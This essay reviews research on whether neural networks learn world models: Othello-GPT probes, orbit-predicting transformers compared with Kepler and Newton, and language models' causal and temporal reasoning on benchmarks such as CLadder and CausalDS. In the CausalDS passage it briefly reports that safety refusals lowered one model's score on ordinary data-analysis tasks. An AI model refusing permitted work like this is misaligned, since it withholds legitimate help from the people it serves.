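
### What the network learns next

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) observes that this theory doesn't predict how a network will generalise to new sequences. Vafa and colleagues designed a related test. They reasoned that scientists use a world model to draw conclusions from small amounts of new data, so a network that has learned a world model should rely on it when it learns a new task.

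Their test, the inductive bias probe, starts by giving each state of the supposed world model a random label, 0 or 1. In the row of five squares, for example, squares 1 and 4 might get a 1 and the others a 0. The researchers briefly retrain the network on 100 histories with these labels and record its answers for other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and then calculate two measures:

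respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

If a network often gives different answers to "right, right" and "right, stay, right", it doesn't respect state. A network that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly, so the second measure is necessary. Two different squares get the same label half the time by chance, so even an ideal learner would get only 1/2 on the second measure. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that the best score is 1.

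A network could respect state but fail to tell squares 2, 3 and 4 apart, because they allow the same next moves. It would merge three of the ten pairs of different squares. If all the pairs were equally common, it would score 1 for respecting state and 0.7 for distinguishing states.

Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on the row and on Othello. The table gives the results for the transformer and the LSTM, an older recurrent design. All the networks were trained on the labelled histories, but the "pretrained" ones had first learned to predict moves.

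| Network | Row: respects state | Row: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The pretrained networks' top predictions were always legal on the row and at least 99% of the time in Othello. But pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The LSTM's better results on the row fit the theorem about recurrent networks, because an LSTM has to keep the counter's position in its running summary, while a transformer can work it out again from the history.

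This test doesn't depend on whether the researcher calls the discs black and white or mine and yours, because it checks only whether two histories lead to the same state. But the researcher still has to choose a world model to test for, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Merging boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks learn a new task by grouping together boards with the same legal next moves, rather than by relying on the board itself. This is much like the imaginary network that merges squares 2, 3 and 4. They retrained one type of network to report the whole board and found that it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

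They also split the second measure by whether two boards allowed the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five types of network scored higher when the legal moves differed, both on the row and in Othello.

The gap explains only a small part of the poor Othello scores. The transformer scored 0.624 overall at distinguishing boards and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare in the test. Most of the shortfall came from pairs with different legal moves, which merging boards by their next moves can't explain.

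A low score for distinguishing boards may also be weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The labels are random, so knowing one board's label doesn't help predict another's. A person who could see every disc might still guess that two boards have the same label because they differ by only one disc. That guess would be reasonable in most tasks, but here it lowers the score. A failure to respect state is harder to excuse, because it means treating two histories differently when they lead to exactly the same board.

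When the transformer was retrained on 500 labelled histories instead of 100, its score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for respecting state fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

Pretraining looked much more useful when the new task was to answer a natural question about the board. For instance, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report which colour had more discs, or whether the top or bottom half had more black discs.

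| Transformer's accuracy | Not pretrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75% | 96% |
| Which half has more black discs | 86% | 97% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 97% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues report these results mainly to show that networks with better scores on their probe do better on such tasks. The results also show that learning to predict moves helped the transformer answer questions about discs, which would be surprising if it had learned only which moves were legal.

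### The crow at the window

Beckmann and Queloz take the Othello experiments as evidence of understanding, which they define as grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds. The first, conceptual understanding, unifies different appearances of one thing. The second, state-of-the-world understanding, is an internal model of how things stand. They call it dynamic if it changes as the world does, and Othello-GPT is their main example. The third, principled understanding, finds a rule behind many facts.

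Beckmann and Queloz borrow an analogy from Kenneth Li. Two friends play Othello and call out their moves while a crow outside the window listens but cannot see the board. After many games the crow starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. One of the friends checks its perch and finds two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the board. She rearranges some of the seeds, and when the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Beckmann and Queloz think it would then be hard to deny that the crow was keeping track of the game.

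Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A suitable program could find jet streams in the climate model's output even if no variable in the model stands for one, and nobody would say the model understands jet streams. They give three replies.

One reply to the sceptic is that linear probes can read the board, so the network has organised the information clearly. Goldstein's hand-built transformer supports the assumption that a network could have done otherwise. But this reply depends on the labels "mine" and "yours". Before Nanda and colleagues tried them, linear probes had failed, and the sceptic could have cited that failure as evidence that the network had not organised the information clearly.

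The patterns for neighbouring squares are also close together, so the network's activity contains a rough map of the board. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that the network uses the map. Beckmann and Queloz note that Li and colleagues found a fainter, more jumbled version of this map even in an untrained network.

Their best reply to the sceptic is that when the network's representation of a single square is edited, it predicts the moves that the new board allows. They add that the network uses the squares together. When Li and colleagues altered the representation of each square in turn, a network trained on random games was sensitive mainly to the squares that made its chosen move legal, while one trained on expert games was also sensitive to distant squares, as a good player would be.

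Beckmann and Queloz limit their claim by noting that Othello is a small, closed world with perfect information, and that the network's shortcuts late in the game show it may not track the board consistently. But they don't discuss what happens when the network is trained on a new task.

Suppose the friends teach the crow to caw once for some boards and twice for others. It sometimes answers differently when two orders of play lead to the same arrangement of seeds, and it often gives the same answer for different arrangements. The friends would conclude that the crow hadn't connected the new task with the seeds. They would still have no reason to deny that it kept track of the game with them, because moving the seeds had already changed its calls.

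Both sets of findings can be right, because editing tests what a network uses to predict moves, while the inductive bias probe tests what it uses to learn a different task. The results also come from different networks, since Vafa and colleagues trained their own, larger transformer. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, at least for much of the game.

Whether it understands the state of the board is less clear, and depends partly on the account of understanding. A model-based account can accept the editing experiments as sufficient evidence, while an ability-based account will give more weight to performance on new tasks. Beckmann and Queloz can't rely on the model-based account alone, because they also say that understanding lets an agent cope with new circumstances. By that standard, the transformer's failure to treat identical boards alike is evidence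 against their view, though its success at comparing numbers of discs supports it.

A useful further test would be to probe Othello-GPT only for the colours of discs that can no longer affect any move. A person who understood the board would still know these colours, and would need them to work out who had won. Training on random games does not reward a network for keeping track of them. If the probe recovered them accurately, Othello-GPT would be tracking more of the board than its predictions require.

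## The orbit predictor and the difference between Kepler and Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws let astronomers calculate where a planet would be, but they didn't explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls each planet towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues, who had found that their retrained networks often treated identical Othello boards differently, based another test on this history. They trained a network to predict orbits and checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's force.

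### An accurate predictor with wrong forces

The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of 1,000 positions, with every coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get here because planets don't move far in a week. A rule that each planet stays where it is would score about 0.998 against the orbit's average position. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

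Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. On the inductive bias probe, it also often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

They also retrained the network on thousands of simulated systems to output only the strength of the force. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's outputs, and it found a different formula each time. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

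| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one retrained network, so it may be simpler to say that the network's answers follow no short formula and that the program fitted the quirks of each sample.

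A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, and the strength of the force depends on that mass, so one could object that the test was unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying the true force at two points on each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also ran a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its outputs in all five samples. The network did not receive the masses, so the comparison isn't quite equal. But the direction of the force doesn't depend on any mass, because the force always points toward the star.

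In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured direction separately, in networks of about the same size. They scored it by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. After retraining on 25 labelled forces per orbit, a plain next-token predictor averaged 0.34. When they doubled the star's mass without further retraining, the score fell to 0.27, although the star was still in the same direction. A version that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict changes in its own internal activity, scored 0.54 and 0.41 on the same two tests. Their plain predictor had far less training data than Vafa and colleagues' network and forecast poorly, so its results are weaker evidence on whether accurate prediction brings knowledge of forces.

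The way the data was generated is a further reason not to expect the original network to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every simulated planet therefore stays on a perfect ellipse, and a predictor that used only ellipses would make no errors. It would make errors in the real solar system, where Jupiter and Saturn pull each other slightly off their ellipses.

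### Numbers, noise and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the network's design and changed three things. They used simpler data, in which a single planet circles a fixed star whose mass is the same in every orbit.

Liu and colleagues began with the bins. A network starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, just as it has none about which words have similar meanings. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe recovered a bin's place on the axis with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, so Liu and colleagues gave theirs the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

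Vafa and colleagues had tried predicting positions as numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. A network that forecasts many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input, and a small mistake can grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. To counter this, they added random errors to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

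Finally, they shortened the network's memory from 100 positions to two. In Newton's mechanics two are enough if the force is known, as they were for the stone thrown into the air. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), whose pull at that distance is 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.02, 0.20). The star's pull brings it instead to (0.98, 0.20), which is 0.04 further left, toward the star. This shift equals the pull multiplied by 0.2². A network that receives only two positions has to calculate this correction in some form, which is very nearly the same as calculating the force.

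Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the numbers that describe the ellipse (the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector along the longer one).

| Approximate R² of the probe | Memory of 2 steps | Memory of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the network with the short memory Newtonian and the one with the long memory Keplerian.

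### Why the Keplerian network predicted better

The Keplerian network made the more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain this by its resistance to noise, and the circular orbit shows roughly how that works. To extend a straight line from two positions, we double the latest one and subtract the one before. If each coordinate has a random error of typical size σ, the result has an error of

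√(2² + 1²) σ ≈ 2.2σ.

With σ = 0.01 the error is 0.022, more than half of the 0.04 that the force contributes. The network then uses each new prediction as one of the two positions from which it calculates the next. A network with 100 positions can fit one ellipse to all of them, which cancels most of the random error, and then follow the curve.

Cleaner data would shrink the Keplerian network's advantage but wouldn't reverse it. The orbits are ellipses, so with perfect measurements both methods would in principle be exactly right. Someone comparing the networks only by their accuracy on such orbits would therefore choose the Keplerian one or, with perfect measurements, have no reason to prefer either.

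*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a view on which a model is valuable if it predicts accurately and efficiently, whether or not it recovers the true mechanism. I see nothing wrong with using this view to choose a network for planets that stay on their ellipses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) objects that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and that tests on data like the training data may not distinguish between rival possibilities.

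### What a readable force amounts to

Liu and colleagues found the force because they already knew Newton's law and looked for it. They acknowledge that a probe requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for. The same probe did worse on the network with the long memory, which is evidence that the probe didn't create the result. But the two networks differ less than their names suggest. When the star's mass never varies, two exact positions a short time apart determine both the force and the ellipse, so either network could calculate either one. The probes measured how directly each quantity could be read from each network.

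The researchers' knowledge of physics also went into the design. Liu and colleagues write that their assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That seems to understate the knowledge they used, because they chose a memory of two steps to match the form of Newton's equations. People took a long time to realise that a body's position and velocity, together with the force on it, determine where it goes next.

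Freeborn raises the same problem with a network fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data Kepler used. One version only fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. Another had elliptical orbits built in and estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn asks how much credit belongs to the hand-built part, but adds that Kepler also searched only a limited family of curves.

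A probe also can't establish that the network uses the force. The obvious test would be to double the network's internal value for the force and see whether the predicted path bends twice as much. Researchers did something similar with Othello-GPT when they edited its internal representation of the discs. *Physics Steering* (2025) applies a similar test to Walrus, a large network trained on physical simulations, by injecting patterns that correspond to physical concepts and seeing how the simulation changes.

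If the Newtonian network passed, it would be calculating a pull and using it to predict the planet's path, but it couldn't connect the pull with the star's mass, which was the same in every orbit it trained on. If the star's mass doubled when the planet in the example was at (1, 0), the planet would next arrive at about (0.96, 0.20). The network would have the same two positions as before, so it would still predict (0.98, 0.20), and it would go on using the old pull at every later step.

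The Newtonian network would do better if a collision changed the planet's speed. Two positions recorded after the collision would give the new speed, and the star's pull would be unchanged. The Keplerian network would be fitting its ellipse partly to positions from before the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a force-based model can handle situations unlike its training data, which is plausible for the collision but not for the heavier star.

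### When the force itself changes

Newton's law does cover the heavier star. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would move from its nearly circular orbit to an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun was about a third of its present distance, and its year would last about 141 days. If half the Sun's mass vanished, the Earth would escape and never return. Kepler's laws can't predict either outcome, because they describe orbits around a Sun whose mass stays the same.

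Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, tested learned simulators on a more drastic change. The simulators received the positions and momenta of three bodies and the strength of gravity, G. In training, G was always positive, so the bodies attracted each other. The researchers then made G negative, which should make them repel each other.

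A simulator that treated G as an ordinary input kept predicting motion closer to attraction at all three negative values of G tested. With more training data, its error rose from 0.76 with 32 training runs to 2.67 with 512, on a scale where 1 equals the variance of the true motion. Another simulator calculated the force as G multiplied by a function it had learned from the same kind of data. It followed the repulsive motion at all three values, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18.

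The designers of the successful simulator built in the rule that a negative G means repulsion when they made the force proportional to G. The simulator learned from training only how the force depends on the bodies' positions. Wang and colleagues showed the risk of this assumption by training the same design on an invented law in which the force depends on G², so that changing the sign of G makes no difference. The simulator fitted the training data well but wrongly predicted that the force would reverse when the sign changed. As with the barometer and the storm, the observations fitted two accounts that imply different outcomes for an intervention.

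A system can get the force right in every case it has encountered and still be wrong about what the force depends on. An answer to "why does the planet curve?" should include some of what the force depends on. "Because the star pulls it" explains little if the person saying it doesn't know whether a heavier star would pull harder.

### Whether Newton explained anything

Newton declined to say what causes gravity. In a note added to his *Principia* in 1713, he wrote that he had not been able to deduce the reason for gravity's properties from the phenomena, and that he would not invent hypotheses. One could conclude from this that he only described the planets more generally than Kepler had, by giving a rule for their accelerations instead of their paths.

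Freeborn treats the difference between Kepler and Newton as one of degree. Kepler took elliptical orbits as a basic fact. Newton derived them, but had to take the inverse-square form of the force as basic. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on fields then offered a reason for that form. An influence that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space covers four times the area at twice the distance, so it is a quarter as strong. Newton and Gauss each explained something their predecessor had assumed, but left something else unexplained. Requiring a real explanation to leave nothing unexplained would rule out every explanation in physics.

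But generality and brevity are not enough for understanding. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, which makes it much shorter but doesn't help anyone understand the heavens. Kepler's laws shorten the catalogue by capturing a pattern in it, and Newton's explain why that pattern holds. Queloz and Beckmann add that two people with equal records of success may differ in how they would handle new and counterfactual cases, which is why we ask people to explain themselves as well as checking their results.

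On this view, Newton's law can both describe and explain. It describes how acceleration depends on mass and distance, including masses and distances that no planet has ever had, so we can use it to work out how planets would move around a heavier Sun. It doesn't explain what carries the pull across empty space, which Newton left open. A predictor could likewise know why planets follow ellipses without knowing why there is gravity. But it would have to predict orbits around a heavier star correctly, using the same principle that it uses for a lighter one.

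A law also rules things out, so it can fail in an informative way. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and in the nineteenth century astronomers found that it rotates faster than Newton's law allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century, even after accounting for the pull of the other planets. This discrepancy counted against the law, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that a black-box predictor can't undergo a crisis of this kind, because its makers can only optimise it again. A network that fits curves could account for Mercury's extra rotation with one more fitted number, without its forecasts becoming less accurate.

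## Language models, trained on text that already speaks of causes and times

A network trained on orbits receives positions without any mention of forces. A language model's training text includes Newton's explanation of the orbits, manuals that explain what moves a barometer's needle, and encyclopedias that give the dates of battles. The people who wrote this text had already identified many of the causes, dates and objects it describes.

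When a language model answers a causal question correctly, the credit may belong to the people who wrote its training text. But that text also gives the model reports of what happened when somebody interfered, which Dummett's trees lacked.

### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of learning that higher places are colder. You can measure the altitude and temperature of many towns and infer which causes which, or you can read about it on Wikipedia. Language models learn the second way, and Zečević and colleagues suggest that only the first is what we mean by understanding.

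The main example is a real correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. If someone made the people of a randomly chosen country eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would still be 1/4. A predictor can't tell from records of chocolate and prizes alone whether that chance would be 1/4 or 1/2. It can tell from the sentence "Wealth explains both", which a language model is trained to predict like any other text.

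Zečević and colleagues describe training on text that already speaks of causes as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what observing a system can establish about interventions on it. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They don't prove this, and concede that two of the three steps a proof would require are probably infeasible.

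Part of the dispute is about what "causal" means. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers correctly about the intervention, wherever it got the answer. By this definition, a model trained on text about chocolate and wealth is causal with respect to questions about chocolate that the text answers. Their claim that language models "cannot be causal" can therefore apply only to questions that nobody has answered in print.

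Their own tests include six questions of that kind, about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got them all. GPT-4 can't have been reciting a fact about Quab, but the questions state each causal link, so the model only had to join them up, which takes logic but no skill at finding causes. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that language models do well on causal questions about common knowledge but struggle to discover new causal knowledge.

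### Text that records interventions

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, object that reading differs from merely observing. They write that the data in a scientific paper "do not become observational if we read the paper ...". Suppose a manual reports that storms followed on 31% of the nights when somebody had pushed the barometer's needle to low. A predictor that has learned this sentence has the figure that the trees couldn't get by watching needles.

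Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could pick up a method for finding causes. They trained a network only to predict the next action in records of an expert at work. In each record, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new way. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

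They then let the network act for itself on systems in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had gone with the highest value of E. The network had to act during the test because observing the new system was not enough, but it had learned how to experiment during training, when it took no actions.

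The same paper tests Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The model plays a game in which the player wins by choosing the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, but isn't told which of the three matters. To find out, the player can change an object so that it is, say, the only striped one, then choose it and see whether it wins. The researchers put four worked examples in Chinchilla's prompt, in which only two of the three features ever mattered, then tested it on games where the third did. It succeeded, provided the examples included explanations and reasoning.

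This counts against the parrot conjecture in its strict form, because Chinchilla could not have learned from its training text which feature mattered in a new game. A defender could rightly say that it was repeating a recipe from the prompt, but a recipe that yields new causal facts is much more useful than a list of old ones. The experiment is still small. The game has three possible answers, and Lampinen and colleagues chose the prompt's examples by how well they worked on the other two features.

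A report of an action can be weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. A diary might record that the lighthouse keeper turned the needle to low and a storm followed, but omit the aching knee that made the keeper turn it.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Training data contain what happened but never what would have happened otherwise, so a model can at best approximate the factual half of the possibilities. This limit is real, but it applies to people too, since nobody has ever observed what would have happened otherwise. People infer it from how they think the mechanism works, and a language model can learn from those inferences as well as from people's observations.

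### Tests on problems that are new

A model that can only recite should fail when the causal structure is new. The benchmark CLadder, released in 2023, seemed to test this. A program generates a causal diagram and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and adds a yes-or-no question whose answer it can calculate. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports scores of 89% to 92% on 100 of these questions for three models trained to reason step by step.

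In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust such scores. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. When they removed the background conditions and the causal diagram from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question cut GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated attempts from 100% to roughly zero. CLadder's questions have been public for years, so models may have learned the patterns of the program that generated them during training.

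Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the questions ask whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, and anyone can answer them by comparing two of the numbers. A model may ignore the diagram there because the diagram isn't needed. Clarke and colleagues also found that models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions had too few numbers to calculate an answer. But someone who reads only that 90% of treated patients recover should guess that the treatment helps. If the recovery rates with and without treatment are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, guessing this way is right three-quarters of the time. This explanation doesn't apply to the versions without any numbers or to the sensitivity to "hard".

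Clarke and colleagues also tested leading models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. The models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. The models' scores are poor, but CounterBench isn't a clean measure of reasoning, because a classifier can do so well on it from surface features.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) sets harder and more realistic problems. Its program creates a new causal structure, generates data from it and writes a story that describes it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while the soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. An AI agent receives the story and a table of noisy data, and can write and run programs to analyse the data. Sometimes the data can't determine the answer even in principle, and the agent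 then scores only if it declines to answer. The trees would need the same skill to say that their records don't show whether the barometer causes storms.

On the roughly 34 tasks in each run with a right-or-wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96%, compared with 81% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69%, but safety refusals affected its result.) The results were stable when Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names but kept the rest of the problem the same. It seems unlikely that a system could do this well by reciting causal facts. But the story tells the agent what influences what, so the benchmark mainly tests reasoning from causal assumptions, and tests finding causes much less.

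*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out a causal structure that nobody has described to it. The agent receives measurements of imaginary crystals. Hidden rules, which change in every episode, determine how the crystals' properties affect one another and a frequency. The agent has to predict the frequency of a new crystal and say which property affects which. The table gives results for GPT-5.2, by now an older model, with six variables. The second score combines the share of proposed causal links that were real with the share of real links that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

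| | Correct predictions | Causal links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Measurements and its own interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent predicted better when it could only observe, but it understood the crystals less well. This resembles the orbit predictor, except that a low score for understanding needn't mean the agent was wrong about the frequency. The frequency depends directly on only some of the properties, so an agent can predict it without knowing how the others are connected.

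Open-ended questions are harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65%. But another language model marked the answers, and half of the score depended on whether the answer spelled out its causal links, so a terse answer could lose marks for its style.

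### What further training adds

Chinchilla had learned only to predict text, and Lampinen's other network only to predict an expert's actions. The leading models of 2026 have also had reinforcement learning, in which a system tries answers or actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. GPT-6 Astra could also run programs during its test. Its score therefore doesn't show how much of its ability came from prediction rather than from further training or tools.

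In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what reinforcement learning contributes. They gave models a complete causal system of ten variables, with all its probabilities, and asked for the probability of an outcome. They trained one group of models by rewarding correct answers reached through written reasoning, and trained the other to state the answer directly.

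On questions about observations and interventions, reinforcement worked better in models with at least 7 billion parameters, partly because it reduced mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. It did not work better when models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions, and the 3-billion-parameter models failed to reason both before and after it. Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement helps only if a model can already reason fairly well. This suggests that much of the ability comes from earlier training, but that training had also taught the models to follow instructions, so we can't credit the ability to prediction alone.

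### Dates, order and the present

Text is as explicit about time as about causes. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) found that linear probes could read dates and places from the internal activity of language models. If a model's activity places the fall of the Bastille in 1789 and the battle of Waterloo in 1815, their order follows from the dates, whichever one a text mentions first. Such a model would have an order of events distinct from the order of its input, which the predictor of film frames lacked.

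The parrot objection applies here too, because encyclopedias print both years. Dating an undated letter from its mention of a half-built bridge would be better evidence, since the model would have to combine facts that no text had put together. Researchers would still have to change the date represented inside the model and see whether its answers about "before" and "after" changed too, as Othello-GPT's predicted moves did when researchers changed the discs it represented.

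Knowing the present date is a different matter. When a pure predictor continues the words "Today's date is", the right prediction depends on when the document was written, and the document may be a letter from 1950. The model is like the railway passenger with a complete timetable and no clock. People also use the model after the cutoff date of its training text.

A language model could still make a reasonable estimate of the current date. Suppose its training text ends in January 2026, developers usually release a model six months after the cutoff, and people then use it for a year. On average, the present is then about a year after the cutoff, so January 2027 is a better guess than January 2026. To reason like this, the model has to apply general facts about language models to itself. An agent that can run programs can simply read the computer's clock. It may also have a use for the date,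 for instance if it has to finish a task by Friday.

### Alexander's argument from levels

Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against people who accept that chatbots have had further training but regard it as a layer on top of a machine that only predicts. Alexander thinks they confuse what shaped a system with what the system does, and that by the same reasoning people would be "next-sense-datum" predictors.

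| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution | AI companies |
| How it mainly learns | By predicting the next sensation | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | How tigers behave, how to add | Probably a similar model of the world |
| How the parts do it | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange patterns of activity in a network |

The second row relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Someone who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if they know that tigers pounce. In Alexander's deliberately simplified account, a child learns to add partly because adding helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But the child need not think about prediction while doing the sum, just as they need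 not think about survival or reproduction.

For the bottom row, Alexander cites work by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To make this next-token prediction, Claude has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position along a helix in six dimensions, because a separate internal signal for every possible count would take up too much room and a single signal that grew with the count would be too imprecise. It then compares the count with the full length of a line by a kind of rotation. Nobody could have deduced this just from knowing that Claude was trained to predict tokens.

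The argument would survive if predictive coding turned out to be wrong about the brain, because the distinction between what shaped a system and how it works doesn't depend on that theory. The parallel between brains and language models would just be less close. As a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten accurately notes, the essay doesn't argue that language models are intelligent, only that calling them next-token predictors is no reason to think they aren't. Likewise, an elaborate way of counting characters isn't evidence that a model understands causes.

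More usefully, Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking what kind of mechanism a model uses for a given task. They think language models contain memorised phrases and crude rules of thumb alongside more general mechanisms. If so, the same model could go wrong when someone deletes the word "hard" and still reason well about irrigation.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an internal signal in an earlier Claude model that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. A sceptic can reply that any good predictor of text will contain signals that correlate with things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz agree that correlation isn't enough, but point out that this signal also affects what the model does. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude responded that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. These findings show that the signal connects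 many descriptions of one object and influences the output, but not that Claude represents the bridge as something that exists when nobody is writing about it.

### Whether causes have to be learned by acting

Alexander's parallel is weakest where the brain moves a body. When someone turns their head, the view changes because they turned it, and they can turn back to check. A language model learning to predict a book can't affect the next word. Ma and Narayanan think this difference matters for understanding causes. They cite John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone handles symbols correctly by following rules, without understanding them. In their view, a system gets from rule-following to understanding by changing something in its surroundings and perceiving the result.

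People seem to learn causes better by acting. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults a machine and four objects. Some of the objects could switch the machine on, either individually or only when all of them were used together. One group chose which objects to test. Each person in a second group watched someone in the first group run tests and saw the results, so both had the same information. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead. When the machine needed all of the right objects together, the groups performed as follows:

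| | Found exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched somebody else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

Acting helped, even though it gave people no extra information. But people who only watched the tests still did far better than chance, which would be about 6% for the objects. This suggests that learning about causes doesn't require interaction, although these people had spent their lives acting on other things.

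Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose their own tests. On this harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 34 of 51 adults. The weakest model succeeded once, so the chance to act was not enough by itself.

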